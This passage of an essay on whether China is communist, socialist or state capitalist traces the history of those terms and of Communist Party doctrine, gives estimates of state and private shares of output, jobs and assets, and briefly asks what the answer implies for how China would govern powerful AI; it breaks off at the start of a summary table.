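# Is China communist or state capitalist, and what the answer implies for how it would govern powerful AI

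## What communism, socialism and state capitalism mean, and how China's system came about

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 and calls the country's system socialist. China also has stock exchanges and a large private sector. The China analyst Andrew Batson, in *Socialist, capitalist, Leninist*, estimates that private firms produce about 60% of output. Pluboard's *World’s billionaires top 4,000 for first time* (2026) reports that Hurun, a research company that ranks the world's wealthy, counted 1,110 dollar billionaires in China as of 15 January 2026, 287 more than a year before, and 1,000 in the United States. People who study the country disagree about whether to call its system communist, socialist, state capitalist or Leninist.

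Batson argues that what outsiders call China's system matters because they use the word to reason about the country, and a wrong one misleads them. He grants that the dispute looks pedantic, since foreigners' choice of word changes nothing in China. Forecasts about powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most human work at least as well as people, are one example of where the word matters. In 2018 Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in the Washington Post that AI under market forces would lead to mass unemployment and an oligopoly of "data billionaires", and that China's "socialist market economy" could offer a solution. Quillette's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* (2022) quotes the passage.

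In 2025 Tomás B. started a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic, titled *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG is the US government, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, is another name for powerful AI). One reader expected China to share the gains more equally because it keeps its capitalists under control and the United States does not. Another replied that this assumes that China is socialist and that socialism makes a government willing to redistribute. *China won’t win the AI race*, an essay posted on the same forum in June 2026, relies little on economic doctrine. It argues that the party is so preoccupied with keeping power that it would see a superhuman AI as a threat to its rule, and might therefore be more willing to stop one.

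### Three senses of "communist"

Part of the trouble is that "communist" has at least three meanings in ordinary use.

Karl Marx described communism as a future society in which the means of production (land, factories, machines) belong to society in common. His *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, notes from 1875 on the draft programme of a German workers' party, divides it into two phases. In the lower phase, just after capitalism, people draw goods in proportion to their work. Society first sets aside part of the total product to replace and expand equipment, insure against accidents, fund administration, schools and health services, and support those who cannot work. Each worker then receives a certificate for the hours worked, less a deduction for these common funds, and exchanges it for goods that took the same number of hours to make. Someone who works 40 hours, of which 10 go to the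 common funds, receives goods that took 30 hours to make. A strong worker therefore gets more than a weak one, and a worker with four children gets no more than a worker with none, which Marx considered inevitable defects. Society can adopt the rule "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" only in the higher phase, when production is abundant and work has become something people want to do.

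People who hope that a Communist Party would hand out the wealth AI creates have roughly that rule in mind. But Marx thought it a mistake to put the main stress on distribution, because who gets what follows from who owns the conditions of production. On that reasoning, a country where private owners hold the factories (or the data centres) will distribute its goods like a capitalist country, even if its rulers call themselves communist.

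In *The State and Revolution*, written in 1917, Lenin called the lower of Marx's two phases socialism and kept communism in the full sense for the higher one. Under socialism, a state would still be needed to protect common ownership and enforce equal pay for equal work. It would wither away only once communism was complete. Lenin presented this as the usual way of speaking, but Weekly Worker's *Lenin’s misreading of Marx* reports no earlier use of the two words to make that distinction, and notes that Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels generally treated them as synonyms. Lenin's distinction nevertheless became orthodoxy. The Soviet party's 1961 programme claimed the final victory of socialism but described communism as still under construction. A Communist Party can therefore say that it runs a socialist country without contradicting its own doctrine.

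In the twentieth century many people came to use "communist" to describe actual economies like the Soviet one, where the state owned the factories and planners decided what they made. Economists more often call this socialism, or a command economy. The economist Barry Naughton (2017) writes in *Is China Socialist?* that China unquestionably had such an economy in 1978, though it was more decentralised and more loosely planned than the Soviet one, and that it had completely discarded the model by the late 1990s.

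A headline about "communist China", finally, may mean only that a Communist Party governs. Political scientists have a more exact term for this. Leninist rule is rule by one disciplined party that penetrates all institutions and appoints their leaders, whatever its economic policy. Batson traces the need for such a word to the Soviet Union after 1956, when Nikita Khrushchev began to drop class struggle as the party's central task and left the party's organisation standing. Scholars wanted a name for a system that had given up socialism's ideological goals and kept its political machinery. Batson borrows a list of the machinery's parts from the political scientist David Shambaugh:

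- a party that dominates politics
- the party's presence in every institution
- the *nomenklatura*, a system by which the party fills leading posts throughout society
- "United Front" work, which means co-opting people outside the party
- repression where co-opting fails
- censorship and control of information

Batson finds every one of these in China before 1978 and every one of them there today.

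For a long time the ambiguity did little harm. Batson describes socialism in the mid-twentieth century as a "package deal" in which a party of this type came with an attempt to abolish private property, so anyone who identified one could safely assume the other. China separated the two after 1978, and people who still use a single word for both now misunderstand each other. Some point to the party and call China communist, others point to the billionaires and say it plainly isn't, and both are right about the feature they cite.

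Communist Party rule does not by itself show that the state will share out AI's wealth according to need, as in Marx's classless society, or that ministries will tell the laboratories what to build, as in a command economy. Either might be true, but each needs its own argument. One such argument is that a party with a monopoly of power and a Marxist creed has the means to bring back public ownership, and perhaps the motive once technology has made abundance possible. That is a claim about the party's intentions, and evidence about what the party teaches and does can support or undermine it, but the party's name cannot. It is also a mistake to treat China's billionaires as proof that the state has given up control of the economy. Their wealth shows that private property exists, but not whether any of them could refuse an order from the party.

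### Who owns, and who decides what to make

Socialism, as an economic system, means common ownership of the main means of production. Capitalism is a system in which private owners hold most productive property and markets coordinate most activity. An economy can have one of these two features of capitalism without the other. Its property may be publicly or privately owned, and in either case what it produces may be decided by planners' orders or by prices and competition.

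Who owns firms is a separate question from whether markets or the state direct them. The two are easy to confuse because the Soviet Union combined state ownership with planning, and the United States combines private ownership with markets. Many economies fit neither pattern. In the 1980s China's township and village enterprises mostly belonged to local governments, yet they sold their goods on markets, and their output grew by about 30% a year. In Nazi Germany industrialists kept their firms, while the state regulated prices and distribution and often directed investment. Figures on ownership alone therefore cannot show how much the state commands, since a privately owned AI company may take instructions from officials and a state-owned one may chase profits.

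### "State capitalism" since 1896

Socialists first used the phrase "state capitalism" as an insult. In August 1896 Wilhelm Liebknecht, a founder of the German Social Democratic Party, complained in *Our Recent Congress*, an article for the British paper *Justice*, that somebody had persuaded the Scottish labour leader Keir Hardie that Germany's socialists were "State Socialists". Liebknecht replied that nobody had fought state socialism harder, or shown more clearly that it "is really State capitalism!" He did not explain why the two were the same, though he had come closer to an explanation the year before. He wrote then that socialists wanted to abolish private property only in the instruments of production, because it gives the possessor power over other people, and that they wanted the commonwealth to take the speculator's place. Presumably a state that workers do not control would hold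 the same power over them as the speculator had.

Lenin used the term "state capitalism", which had been an insult, almost approvingly. In *The Tax in Kind*, Lenin (1921) defended the New Economic Policy, or NEP, under which the Soviet government stopped requisitioning grain, took a fixed tax instead and let peasants sell what was left. The pamphlet reprints a 1918 passage in which he listed five kinds of economy existing side by side in Russia: subsistence farming, small producers selling goods, private capitalism, state capitalism and socialism. Small producers predominated. He argued that state capitalism and socialism were on the same side against them, since both required the state to keep account of what people made and where it went.

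Lenin used a numerical example to show why workers should tolerate capitalists under state control. In it, workers produce goods worth 1,000 but lose 200 to profiteering, embezzlement and evasion. A politically conscious worker, he argued, would willingly give up 300 instead in return for order and organisation, because a workers' government could later cut the payment to 100 or 50. His model was Germany, which he thought had the most advanced large-scale industry and planning in the world, although they served landowners and capitalists. He wrote that replacing their state with a workers' state would create all the conditions necessary for socialism.

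The argument depends on the claim that the workers hold the state. Anyone who doubts that the Bolshevik party ruled on the workers' behalf has no reason to think that its capitalism leads to socialism, and later Marxists disputed this claim. In 1950 C. L. R. James, Raya Dunayevskaya and Grace Lee Boggs, writing in the United States, called Stalin's Soviet Union state capitalist because it extracted a surplus from its workers much as a private employer would. In 1941 the German social scientist Friedrich Pollock had already distinguished democratic from totalitarian state capitalism. In the totalitarian kind, he thought, business managers, high officials and party leaders merged into a new ruling group that dominated everyone else.

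The phrase came back after the 2008 financial crisis, this time mostly among defenders of free markets. They applied it to countries with large state-owned enterprises (companies in which the state holds a majority stake), national oil companies and sovereign wealth funds, including Norway and Brazil as well as Russia and China. Scholars have since settled on a more neutral meaning: a market economy with private firms in which the state keeps a dominant role through ownership, credit and appointments. They usually exclude post-war Japan and South Korea because private companies dominated those countries' leading industries, even though officials steered them.

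Whether a country must be either communist or state capitalist depends on how the terms are used. Lenin thought a Communist Party could preside over state capitalism on the way to socialism. For James and his colleagues, calling a country state capitalist meant denying that it was socialist. The modern definition does not depend on who governs, so it can cover both Norway and China. Batson has used "state capitalism" for China but finds the term unsatisfactory for that reason.

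### China's economy since 1949

China's leaders built a command economy within about ten years of taking power. In the 1950s the party ran a series of campaigns that persuaded or forced business owners to hand their assets to the state. City dwellers came to depend on their work unit, the state enterprise or office that employed them, for welfare as well as wages. In the countryside the party first redistributed the landlords' land, then gathered peasants into collectives of hundreds of families in 1956. During the Great Leap Forward, a drive for rapid industrial growth that began in 1958, it gathered them into still larger communes. Officials took too much grain, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people.

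Mao Zedong died in 1976, and from 1978 Deng Xiaoping led what the party calls "reform and opening". Collectives kept the land but leased plots to households, who could sell whatever they grew beyond a state quota. Four coastal zones opened to foreign investors in 1979. Private businesses spread well before the law allowed for them, and some registered as collective firms for protection. The government did not legalise private companies with more than eight employees until 1988. Deng knew the Soviet precedent, Lenin's New Economic Policy, and said in 1985 that perhaps Lenin "had a good idea" with it. His remark opens a modern edition of Lenin's *Concessions and the Development of Capitalism* (1921), a speech that defends contracts with foreign capitalists.

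In 1992 the party adopted the "socialist market economy" as its official aim, which established in doctrine that a socialist country could let markets coordinate most of its economy. This left open what would happen to the state's own factories, many of which were losing money and running up bad debts at the state banks. In the late 1990s the state adopted a policy for them under the slogan "grasp the big, release the small". Between 1997 and 2003 about 85% of the industrial firms owned by local governments were restructured, and many of these were sold or closed. Millions of workers lost their jobs and the "iron rice bowl", the cradle-to-grave welfare that came with state employment. Naughton calls the China of those years "Wild West Capitalism". The party began admitting private entrepreneurs as members after a decision in 2001, the year China joined the World Trade Organization.

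However, the state kept the big firms. In 2003 it put the largest centrally owned ones under a single agency, which listed many of them on stock exchanges while keeping control. Officials also kept control of state banks, land and senior appointments, and foreign observers revived the term state capitalism to describe this mixture.

The party's own role has grown since the late 2000s. The shift began before Xi Jinping became leader in 2012. A 2006 plan aimed to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and the financial crisis weakened the case for relying on exports and freer markets. Xi's government at first promised to give markets the decisive role in allocating resources, but the reforms stalled or caused turmoil. The leadership then turned to party organisations inside companies, state investment in private firms and a much broader idea of national security. Some political scientists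 now call the system "party-state capitalism" to indicate that political control has come to outrank growth.

Batson thinks it reasonable to see the whole reform era as a "long NEP". The Soviet NEP lasted less than a decade before Stalin forced peasants into collective farms. China's version has lasted nearly fifty years, and so far the party has tightened its control over private business without trying to abolish it.

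## What the Communist Party says its system is

The Communist Party says China is socialist but still in the "primary stage" of socialism, which will last for more than a century. Private firms and markets are useful in this stage, so the party's account allows for China's billionaires. The party says communism remains its goal but gives no date for reaching it. The state constitution and the party's constitution both contain this account, and successive leaders have argued for it in speeches.

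### The state and party constitutions

The state constitution dates from 1982, and the legislature has amended it five times, most recently in 2018. NPC Observer's *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2023) gives the current text in English. Article 6 bases the economy on public ownership of the means of production, which covers both state property and the property of collectives such as villages. Its rule of distribution is "to each according to his work", roughly Marx's rule for the lower phase of communism. The article's second paragraph loosens both requirements during the primary stage of socialism. Public ownership need only be "dominant" while other forms develop beside it, and payment for work need only be the main form of income, which leaves room for profits, rents and dividends.

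Article 7 of the constitution calls the state-owned economy the "leading force", and under Article 10 the state owns all urban land. Article 11 describes private business, which the state encourages and guides but also controls, as "an important component" of the socialist market economy. The 1988 amendment, in China Daily's *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2015), ranked the private sector lower, as "a complement to the socialist public economy". The constitution still ranks public property above private property. Article 12 describes socialist public property as "sacred and inviolable", while Article 13 describes lawful private property only as inviolable.

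None of these articles quantifies "dominant". If private firms produce most of China's output, as Batson estimates, public ownership does not dominate by that measure, and the claim that it does has to rest on something else, such as public ownership of land, banks and the largest companies. Article 1 contains a different criterion. Since 2018 it has made the leadership of the Communist Party the "defining feature" of socialism with Chinese characteristics. By that criterion, China stays socialist as long as the party rules, even if ownership changes.

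The *Constitution of the Communist Party of China*, published in English by the party's theoretical journal Qiushi (2023), binds the party's roughly 100 million members. A party congress last revised it in October 2022. It makes communism the party's "highest ideal and ultimate goal", achievable only once socialist society is "fully developed and highly advanced". Until then, members must develop the economy, keep public ownership as the mainstay, let markets play the decisive role in allocating resources, and encourage some people and areas to become well-off first. According to the constitution, class struggle will continue and might even sharpen, but it is no longer the main contradiction. The 2022 congress also added a commitment to realise common prosperity gradually (China Daily, *Full text of resolution on Party Constitution amendment*, 2022).

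### The reasoning behind the primary stage

The doctrine addresses a conflict between Marx's theory and China's history. Marx expected socialism to follow capitalism, after capitalists had built modern industry. The Chinese party took power in a poor farming country and did away with private business within a decade. In Marx's theory, a society's productive forces (its tools, skills and technology) limit which forms of property can work, so a party that abolishes private ownership too early will leave people equally poor.

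Zhao Ziyang, then the party's acting leader, told its congress in October 1987 that China was already socialist, because the party held power and public ownership had replaced private ownership in the 1950s. But China had become socialist without the industry that Marx expected to exist already, he said, so it had to build under socialism what Western countries had built under capitalism. The party constitution describes this period as a stage that "cannot be bypassed".

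The party defends markets on this basis. If growth is the main task of this stage, the party should use whatever produces it, including private employers and foreign investors. In its view, using them does not make the country capitalist, because the party keeps political power and the most important public assets, and can therefore steer the new wealth towards everyone later. The aim is common prosperity, with full communism to follow at some later point.

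The Los Angeles Times' *China's New Economic Plan* (1987) described Zhao's theory as "ideologically justifying anything that contributes to economic growth". Zhao lost his post in 1989 after opposing the use of force against the Tiananmen protesters. His successor, Jiang Zemin, brought the theory back in 1997 without citing him, the South China Morning Post reported.

Deng Xiaoping defended socialism mostly by its results. In 1984 he told Japanese visitors that capitalism could not have ended China's chaos or its poverty (quoted by Elizabeth Economy in the Hoover Institution's *The China Model*). He made a fuller argument in early 1992, on a tour of the south, when conservatives in the party were warning that his special economic zones put China on the capitalist road. In *Excerpts from Talks Given in Wuchang, Shenzhen, Zhuhai and Shanghai* (1992), he replied that members should judge a policy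 by whether it promotes the productive forces of a socialist society, strengthens the socialist state and raises living standards. He argued that Shenzhen met this test, since foreign-invested firms made up only a quarter of its economy, they paid taxes and wages, and China learned technology and management from them. "More important," he added, "political power is in our hands."

Deng also denied that planning makes an economy socialist. He argued that planning and markets are both means, since capitalist countries plan and socialist countries have markets. He defined the essence of socialism as developing the productive forces, eliminating exploitation and polarisation, and finally achieving prosperity for all.

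Deng's tests for socialism are much weaker than his definition of it. South Korea, which he cited as an example of rapid development, raised output and living standards with a capitalist economy, so doing so cannot show that a country is socialist. Ending exploitation and polarisation would show it, but Deng postponed that. He said richer regions should pay more to help poorer ones, but not too soon, because this would dampen the richer regions' vitality. He thought the right time might be the end of the twentieth century.

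Jiang applied the same reasoning to the state's own factories. His report to the 1997 congress, which opens *Selected Works of Jiang Zemin, Volume II* (2012), admitted that some state enterprises were in poor condition. *Speech by President Jiang Zemin of The People's Republic of China*, which he gave in the United States that autumn, summarised the new line that public ownership "can take diversified forms" and that the party should use joint-stock companies "without hesitation". A firm that had sold shares to outsiders could still count as publicly owned if the state kept control. The 1997 report also loosened the meaning of "dominant". The state sector could shrink as a share of the economy without endangering socialism, as long as public assets still predominated overall and the state controlled the vital industries.

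Business Standard's *China Congress Opens With Call For State Sell-Off* raised the possibility of mass privatisation. From the left, Green Left's *Privatisation push at Chinese CP congress* warned that provincial officials would treat Jiang's phrase as a licence to loot. The sales and closures of the following years roughly matched both predictions, and the party never had to use the word "privatisation".

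### Xi on socialism and capitalism

In *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2024), Xi Jinping says that socialism with Chinese characteristics "is socialism and nothing else". He notes that some people call the system "state capitalism", "capitalist socialism" or "new bureaucratic capitalism", and dismisses all three labels as "completely wrong". The text is the official English version of a speech he gave to the party's Central Committee on 5 January 2013, less than two months after he became leader. The party first published a version of the speech in 2019.

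Xi supports this with a list of what China must keep, including the party's leadership, Marxism-Leninism, the people's congresses, and the dominance of public ownership alongside other forms. Without them, he argues, the system would no longer be socialist. This does not really answer the claim that China is state capitalist in the term's modern, neutral sense. Most of the list is political, and its economic item roughly describes the mixture of ownership that scholars mean by the term. He disagrees with them about what the mixture is for and where it leads.

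Xi says capitalism will perish and socialism will win, but that the process will be long and "tortuous". He tells party members to recognise capitalism's ability to regulate itself, and to accept that developed Western countries will lead in the economy, technology and military power for a long time. He concludes that China should both cooperate and compete with them. He quotes Deng's estimate that building socialism could take dozens of generations, and remarks that only seventy-odd separate the present from Confucius. Yet he criticises members who think communism is an illusion. He says the Soviet Union collapsed partly because its Communist Party repudiated Lenin, Stalin and its own history until party organisations stopped working and troops stopped obeying. He warns his own party against repudiating Mao in the same way.

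### Common prosperity and the warning against "welfarism"

Common prosperity is the part of the party's doctrine that sounds most like a promise to share wealth. Xi explained it in a speech to the party's top economic commission in August 2021, and Qiushi published an excerpt that October. The English version is Xi's *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (2022).

He opens with Deng's lesson that "poverty is not socialism" and argues that the party should now put more weight on sharing, partly because common prosperity will strengthen the basis of its long-term rule. He cites countries where the middle class has collapsed and populism has surged as a warning. He adds that new technology has affected jobs and incomes, sometimes for the worse, and that the party must deal with the damage. The goal is prosperity for everyone, in material and non-material life, without "rigid egalitarianism".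 Income gaps should start to narrow by 2025, everyone should have equitable access to basic public services by 2035, and the country should basically achieve the goal by the middle of the century. Deng had imagined starting to redistribute fifty years earlier.

Four principles govern the effort. People should get rich through work and innovation, and not give in to "lying flat", a slang term for opting out of competition. The country keeps its mixture of public and private ownership. The government does what it can afford. And everyone must be patient. Xi then names six areas of work:

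- more balanced growth between regions and industries, with fairer public spending across regions and support for small firms
- a larger middle-income group, drawing in graduates, skilled workers, small business owners and rural migrants, with reform of hukou, the household registration that ties many public benefits to a person's registered place
- fairer access to education, pensions, medical insurance, basic income support and housing
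- stricter regulation of high incomes, through better income and consumption taxes, trials of a real estate tax, incentives for charity and action against illegal earnings
- "non-material" prosperity, which covers culture and education in patriotism, collectivism and socialism
- rural development, including infrastructure, farm industry and help for people at risk of falling back into poverty

The passage that has attracted the most attention abroad comes from the principle about affordability. The government "cannot take on everything", Xi writes, and should concentrate on basic needs. Even when China is richer, it must not "go overboard with social security" and must avoid "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". The financial magazine Caixin's version, Xi's *Full Text* (2021), similarly describes a trap of welfarism "that encourages laziness", so the harshness does not come from the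 official translators.

Xi objects to generous benefits on the grounds that China cannot yet afford them and that they make people idle. Economic growth would remove only the first objection, and he says explicitly that his warning will still apply when China is wealthier. Anyone who expects the party to expand benefits just because China is richer has to explain why Xi would drop the second objection.

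Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, found little anti-capitalism in the speech either, and noted that Xi praised entrepreneurs and wanted lower taxes on small businesses. An official commentary in China Daily (2021) denied that common prosperity meant "robbing the rich to help the poor". Xi wants to restrain the rich by taxing and regulating them and encouraging them to donate, but nothing in the speech suggests taking over their companies.

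### The private economy law and the new five-year plan

China's legislature passed its first law devoted to the private sector, the Private Economy Promotion Law, on 30 April 2025, and it took effect three weeks later. It promises private firms equal treatment in entering markets and bidding for contracts, and forbids officials to impose fines and fees without a legal basis. It also writes into law the party's pledge to develop the public sector and support the private one, and requires the private economy to develop under party leadership. A company can now cite the law against a local government that improperly takes money from its accounts, but the courts that would hear the complaint answer to the same party as the local government.

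The five-year plan for 2026–2030 continues the pairing. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Central Committee called for bigger and stronger state-owned enterprises and also for officials to carry out the private economy law. It promised "solid" steps toward common prosperity by 2030, nearly the same promise Xi had made for 2025. Some of the egalitarian policies are funded, though. Qingjie Xia, an economist at Peking University, reports in *Why China Succeeds* (2026) that the government is keeping up its anti-poverty policies and spending in targeted poor regions through the new plan.

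### Do the leaders mean it?

Some scholars think Chinese leaders believe the doctrine and act on it. Tanner Greer, who translated the 2013 speech in *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019), argues that Xi is convinced he leads a system distinct from the capitalist world and sees threats to it in ideological terms. Xi gave the speech to senior party members, and the public could not read it for six years. This supports Greer's argument, because Xi was hardly performing for foreigners or voters. In the essay collection *The Life of the Party* (edited by Chiu, Kardon and Kelly, 2025), the historian Anthony Saich likewise describes a party that uses ideology to guide policy as well as to interpret history.

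The Party's statements have also had some predictive value. In November 2013 the Central Committee promised both a decisive role for markets and a dominant position for public ownership, and observers argued over which promise counted. Economy writes that over the next seven years the leadership resolved any contradiction in favour of the state, as a literal reading of Xi's January speech would have predicted.

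Sceptics argue that doctrine only justifies what leaders have already decided to do for other reasons. Private businesses were spreading long before the constitution allowed them in 1988, and Deng's special economic zones had been running for more than a decade when he explained why they were socialist. Economy calls "socialism with Chinese characteristics" a vague descriptor that gave leaders space to experiment. Jiang sold off state firms and Xi has enlarged them, yet both affirmed the dominance of public ownership, so the doctrine can't be used to predict which policy leaders will choose.

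I find this persuasive about slogans — but it leaves the fights over wording unexplained.

The party's official formula made economic development its one central task. In 1991 and 1992 the party ideologue Deng Liqun wanted to add a second, class struggle against "peaceful evolution", the party's term for a slow slide into Western-style capitalism. In a 1992 essay that DeLong reposted in *READING*, Roderick MacFarquhar judged that Deng Xiaoping, by then in his late eighties, made his southern tour mainly to combat Deng Liqun and his allies. Deng Xiaoping's effort suggests that the official formula constrained what the party's leaders could do.

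Batson takes a position between these two. In *What is socialist about "socialism with Chinese characteristics"?* he asks which policies Chinese leaders must keep to call themselves socialist, and finds the answer in a 1985 interview with Deng. Deng promised that the public sector would always predominate and that development would seek common prosperity and avoid polarisation. Batson suggests that in practice this has meant a large role for state-owned enterprises and generous programmes for poorer regions, such as the western development drive of 1999 and the later one for the northeast. Leaders have kept both policies, although he says they cause waste. The regional programmes are a modest kind of egalitarianism, since money for a poor province does not necessarily reach its poor people. On this view, doctrine rules out some options and leaders choose among the rest.

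### The campaign against technology companies

These views lead to different readings of the campaign against China's technology companies. In September 2020 the Central Committee issued guidelines warning that the growth of private business had brought new "risks and challenges", and Xi said that entrepreneurs must follow the party. In late October Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, his payments and lending company, which would have been the largest in history. In December the leadership vowed to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital", a phrase Xi used again in his common prosperity speech. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021, and that summer they pulled the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores and barred companies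 from making a profit on tutoring in school subjects. After Xi's speech, Quartz reported, technology companies hurried to pledge billions of dollars to charity.

The easing began in spring 2022, when the economy was slowing badly and the leadership promised to support internet platforms. In January 2023 a senior financial official said the clean-up of 14 platform companies' financial businesses was basically complete. In February 2025 Xi held a televised meeting with entrepreneurs, including Ma, and the private economy law followed within three months.

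If leaders act on socialist conviction, the campaign should have been an early step in reining in private wealth, and it should have lasted or led to public ownership of the platforms or heavy taxes on their owners. The campaign's start fits this account fairly well. Minxin Pei, in *The Origins and Implications of Xi Jinping's "Common Prosperity" Agenda* (2021), dates Xi's decision to put common prosperity on the party's agenda to the end of October 2020, just before regulators stopped Ant, so officials did not invent the slogan afterwards to excuse the campaign. But the later easing fits badly. A believer in the primary stage could reply that growth comes first and that Xi relaxed the campaign when growth was in danger, but by that reasoning almost any policy would count as faithful to the doctrine.

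Sceptics would expect officials to act against particular dangers (risky lending, data leaving the country, a tycoon who criticises them), to justify this in socialist language, and to drop that language when they needed investment. This view explains the timing of the retreat better than sincere belief in socialism does, but it explains the breadth of the campaign less well. Ma's speech might explain what happened to Ant, but hardly why officials wiped out most of the profits of a tutoring industry that had not challenged anyone.

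Batson's view implies that the party would neither nationalise the companies nor leave them alone, and that it would ease off without giving up its claim to lead them. This is what happened, as the founders kept their shares and the law that reassured them also affirmed the party's leadership. However, the prediction was easy to get right because it covers a wide range of outcomes and gives no dates. Meg Rithmire, another contributor to the volume Chiu co-edited, describes the dynamics missing from this prediction as a recurring pattern of accommodation and reprisal, in which the party uses markets to strengthen its control and then punishes capitalists when it sees a political reason to. She observes that businesspeople have learned to expect the next reprisal and plan for the short term.

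## Who owns and who controls Chinese companies

China had more than 58 million private firms in 2025, over 90% of all its businesses, according to the state broadcaster CGTN's *What's been fueling China's private sector since 2025?* (2026). Yet state firms hold almost 90% of financial-sector assets. Whether China looks capitalist or socialist can therefore depend on whether one counts firms or financial assets.

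Shareholdings also don't fully show who controls a company. The party can influence companies in which the state owns little or nothing, and nobody can count that influence the way they count shares.

### Output and jobs

China's statistics office does not publish GDP by type of owner, so economists have to estimate the state's share. In *How Much Do State-Owned Enterprises Contribute to China's GDP and Employment?*, a 2019 World Bank note, Zhang used two methods to estimate that it was 23–28% in 2017. The first started from Chinese leaders' statement in 2018 that private firms produce more than 60% of GDP. Zhang accepted this, estimated that foreign firms produced 9.7% and farm households 7.2%, and assigned the remaining 23% to the state. The second method estimated state firms' share of output in each sector from their share of its revenue, staff or assets, which gave a total of 27.5%.

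The subtraction depends on the leaders' round number and on Zhang's assumption that their 60% leaves out foreign firms and farmers. The sector figures are more informative. Zhang estimated the state's share at about 88% in finance and 77% in transport and post, but only 21% in industry and 9% in hotels and restaurants. The economist Carsten Holz, who also worked sector by sector, had estimated the total at 39% for 2015, so the uncertainty is larger than Zhang's range suggests. Batson (2021), in *Is China experiencing an advance of the state sector?*, calculated that state firms usually produce 25–30% of GDP. He found that this share had hardly changed in 25 years and was about the same under Xi as under his predecessor.

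State firms employ far fewer people than their output would suggest. They reported about 35 million staff in 2017, or 4.5% of all employment. After subtracting the jobs at every other kind of employer from the national total, Zhang found another 91 million with no identified employer. Some of these workers may be migrants and temporary workers whom state firms do not report as staff. If state firms employed all of them, their share would be 16%, so Zhang gives a range of 5–16%. In 1996, before the mass layoffs, state firms had about 24% of all jobs, according to Rhodium Group's *Fire Sale*, a study of what China could raise by selling state assets.

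The World Economic Forum's *The role of China's state-owned companies explained* (2019) repeats the common claim that private firms account for 60% of GDP and 80% of urban employment. The 80% figure is best avoided because it appears to include rural workers. In Zhang's data, 341 million people worked in private firms or for themselves in 2017, equal to 80% of the number of urban jobs, but about 114 million of them worked in the countryside. Without them, the share is about 53%.

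The other statistic is also misleading. An official series shows state firms' share of urban jobs falling from over 75% in 1980 to under 15% since 2016. *The Private Sector Advances in China* (Huang and Véron 2022) points out that the series typically omits the big state firms that have become shareholding companies and includes schools and hospitals.

### Assets, large companies and national wealth

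State firms use a lot of capital. Among industrial firms with annual sales above 20 million yuan, in 2017 they had 18% of the workers, 23% of the revenue and 39% of the assets. *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (2024), an OECD paper, finds that state enterprises in industry tend to be less productive than private ones and to carry more debt. A measure based on assets therefore makes the state look bigger than one based on output.

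Two official sources together suggest that, at the end of 2023, state firms held about 88% of assets in China's financial sector and 40% of assets in the rest of the economy, excluding farming. Xinhua's *Value of China's State-owned assets stable in 2023* (2024) reports that state financial firms had assets of 445.1 trillion yuan and other state firms 371.9 trillion. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2024) puts the totals for all organisations outside farming at 505.9 trillion yuan in finance and 933.2 trillion elsewhere. The 40% is rough, because the census total includes government offices and schools, and the two sources may treat companies' holdings in each other differently. A bank's assets are mostly loans made with depositors' money, so the 88% indicates who decides on lending much more than who is rich.

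The debate about whether Xi has rolled back private business is mostly about the largest companies. Huang and Véron call a company private only if state bodies hold less than 10% of its equity, mixed if they hold between 10% and 50%, and state-owned if they hold more than 50%. Official statistics instead classify companies by their "actual controller", which can miss large state holdings. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, disclosed that it had no actual controller. But at the end of 2020, companies under the central government's asset agency owned 23.3% of SMIC and a state chip fund owned another 9.7%, which made the central government its largest shareholder.

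Deng predicted in 1980 that private investment would cover "only a small percentage of the Chinese economy". Among the largest companies, this held for a long time. In 2004 fifteen Chinese companies were on Fortune magazine's list of the world's 500 largest by revenue, and all were state-owned. By 2020 the list had 130 Chinese companies, of which 32 were private and earned 19% of the group's revenue. Huang and Véron found hardly any privatisation among the largest companies. Private companies joined the list by growing faster than state ones in electronics, batteries, electric cars and internet services. Finance, telecoms, energy and transport stayed with the state.

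The two researchers also track the 100 largest listed Chinese companies by market value, and the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, updates the series twice a year. Private companies made up 8% of the total value at the end of 2010 and more than half in 2020. Their share peaked at 55.4% in mid-2021 and fell to about a third by mid-2024, the South China Morning Post reported. Caixin's *Chart of the Day* (2023) gives 42.8% for the end of 2022. By mid-2026 the private share had risen back to 41%, according to the Peterson Institute (2026), and 27 of the 100 companies had never been on the list before.

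Rhodium Group reports that majority-state companies rose from roughly 31% of the top 100 companies' market value in 2021 to 54% in 2024. Changes in share prices can produce such a rise without any nationalisation. Technology shares fell when regulators cracked down on the sector, so banks and oil companies made up more of the total. Still, the private share fell for longer than Huang and Véron expected. They wrote in 2022 that there was "no compelling indication" of a turn back to state dominance, but the private share declined for two more years. It has since recovered about a third of the loss.

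Piketty, Yang and Zucman (2017), in *Capital Accumulation, Private Property and Rising Inequality in China, 1978-2015*, used the broadest measure, national wealth, which is the value of everything in the country that anyone can own, minus debts. They estimate that the public share fell from about 70% in 1978 to 30% in 2015. It fell because private wealth grew from one year's worth of national income to more than four and a half, while public wealth stayed at roughly two and a half years' worth. Much of the growth in private wealth was in housing, of which households owned about half in 1978 and over 95% in 2015. The state kept a larger share of companies. In 2015 it still owned close to 60% of all company equity, while private Chinese owners had 30% and foreigners 10%, and its share had stopped falling in about 2006.

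Farmland was hard to classify as public or private in these estimates, because farmers can use and pass on their plots but lose them if they give up their rural hukou. Piketty and colleagues assumed that 70% of its value was public in 1978 and 40% in 2015. Assuming a different split makes little difference to the recent figures, since farmland has shrunk to less than a tenth of national wealth. For comparison, Western governments owned 15–25% of national wealth in the 1970s and own close to nothing today once their debts are subtracted. The estimates for China end in 2015, but the World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth Inequality* describes East Asia as the only region where public wealth is substantial and still rising.

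| Measure | Date | Share | Who counts as state or private | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses | 2025 | over 90% private | private enterprises in official counts | CGTN |
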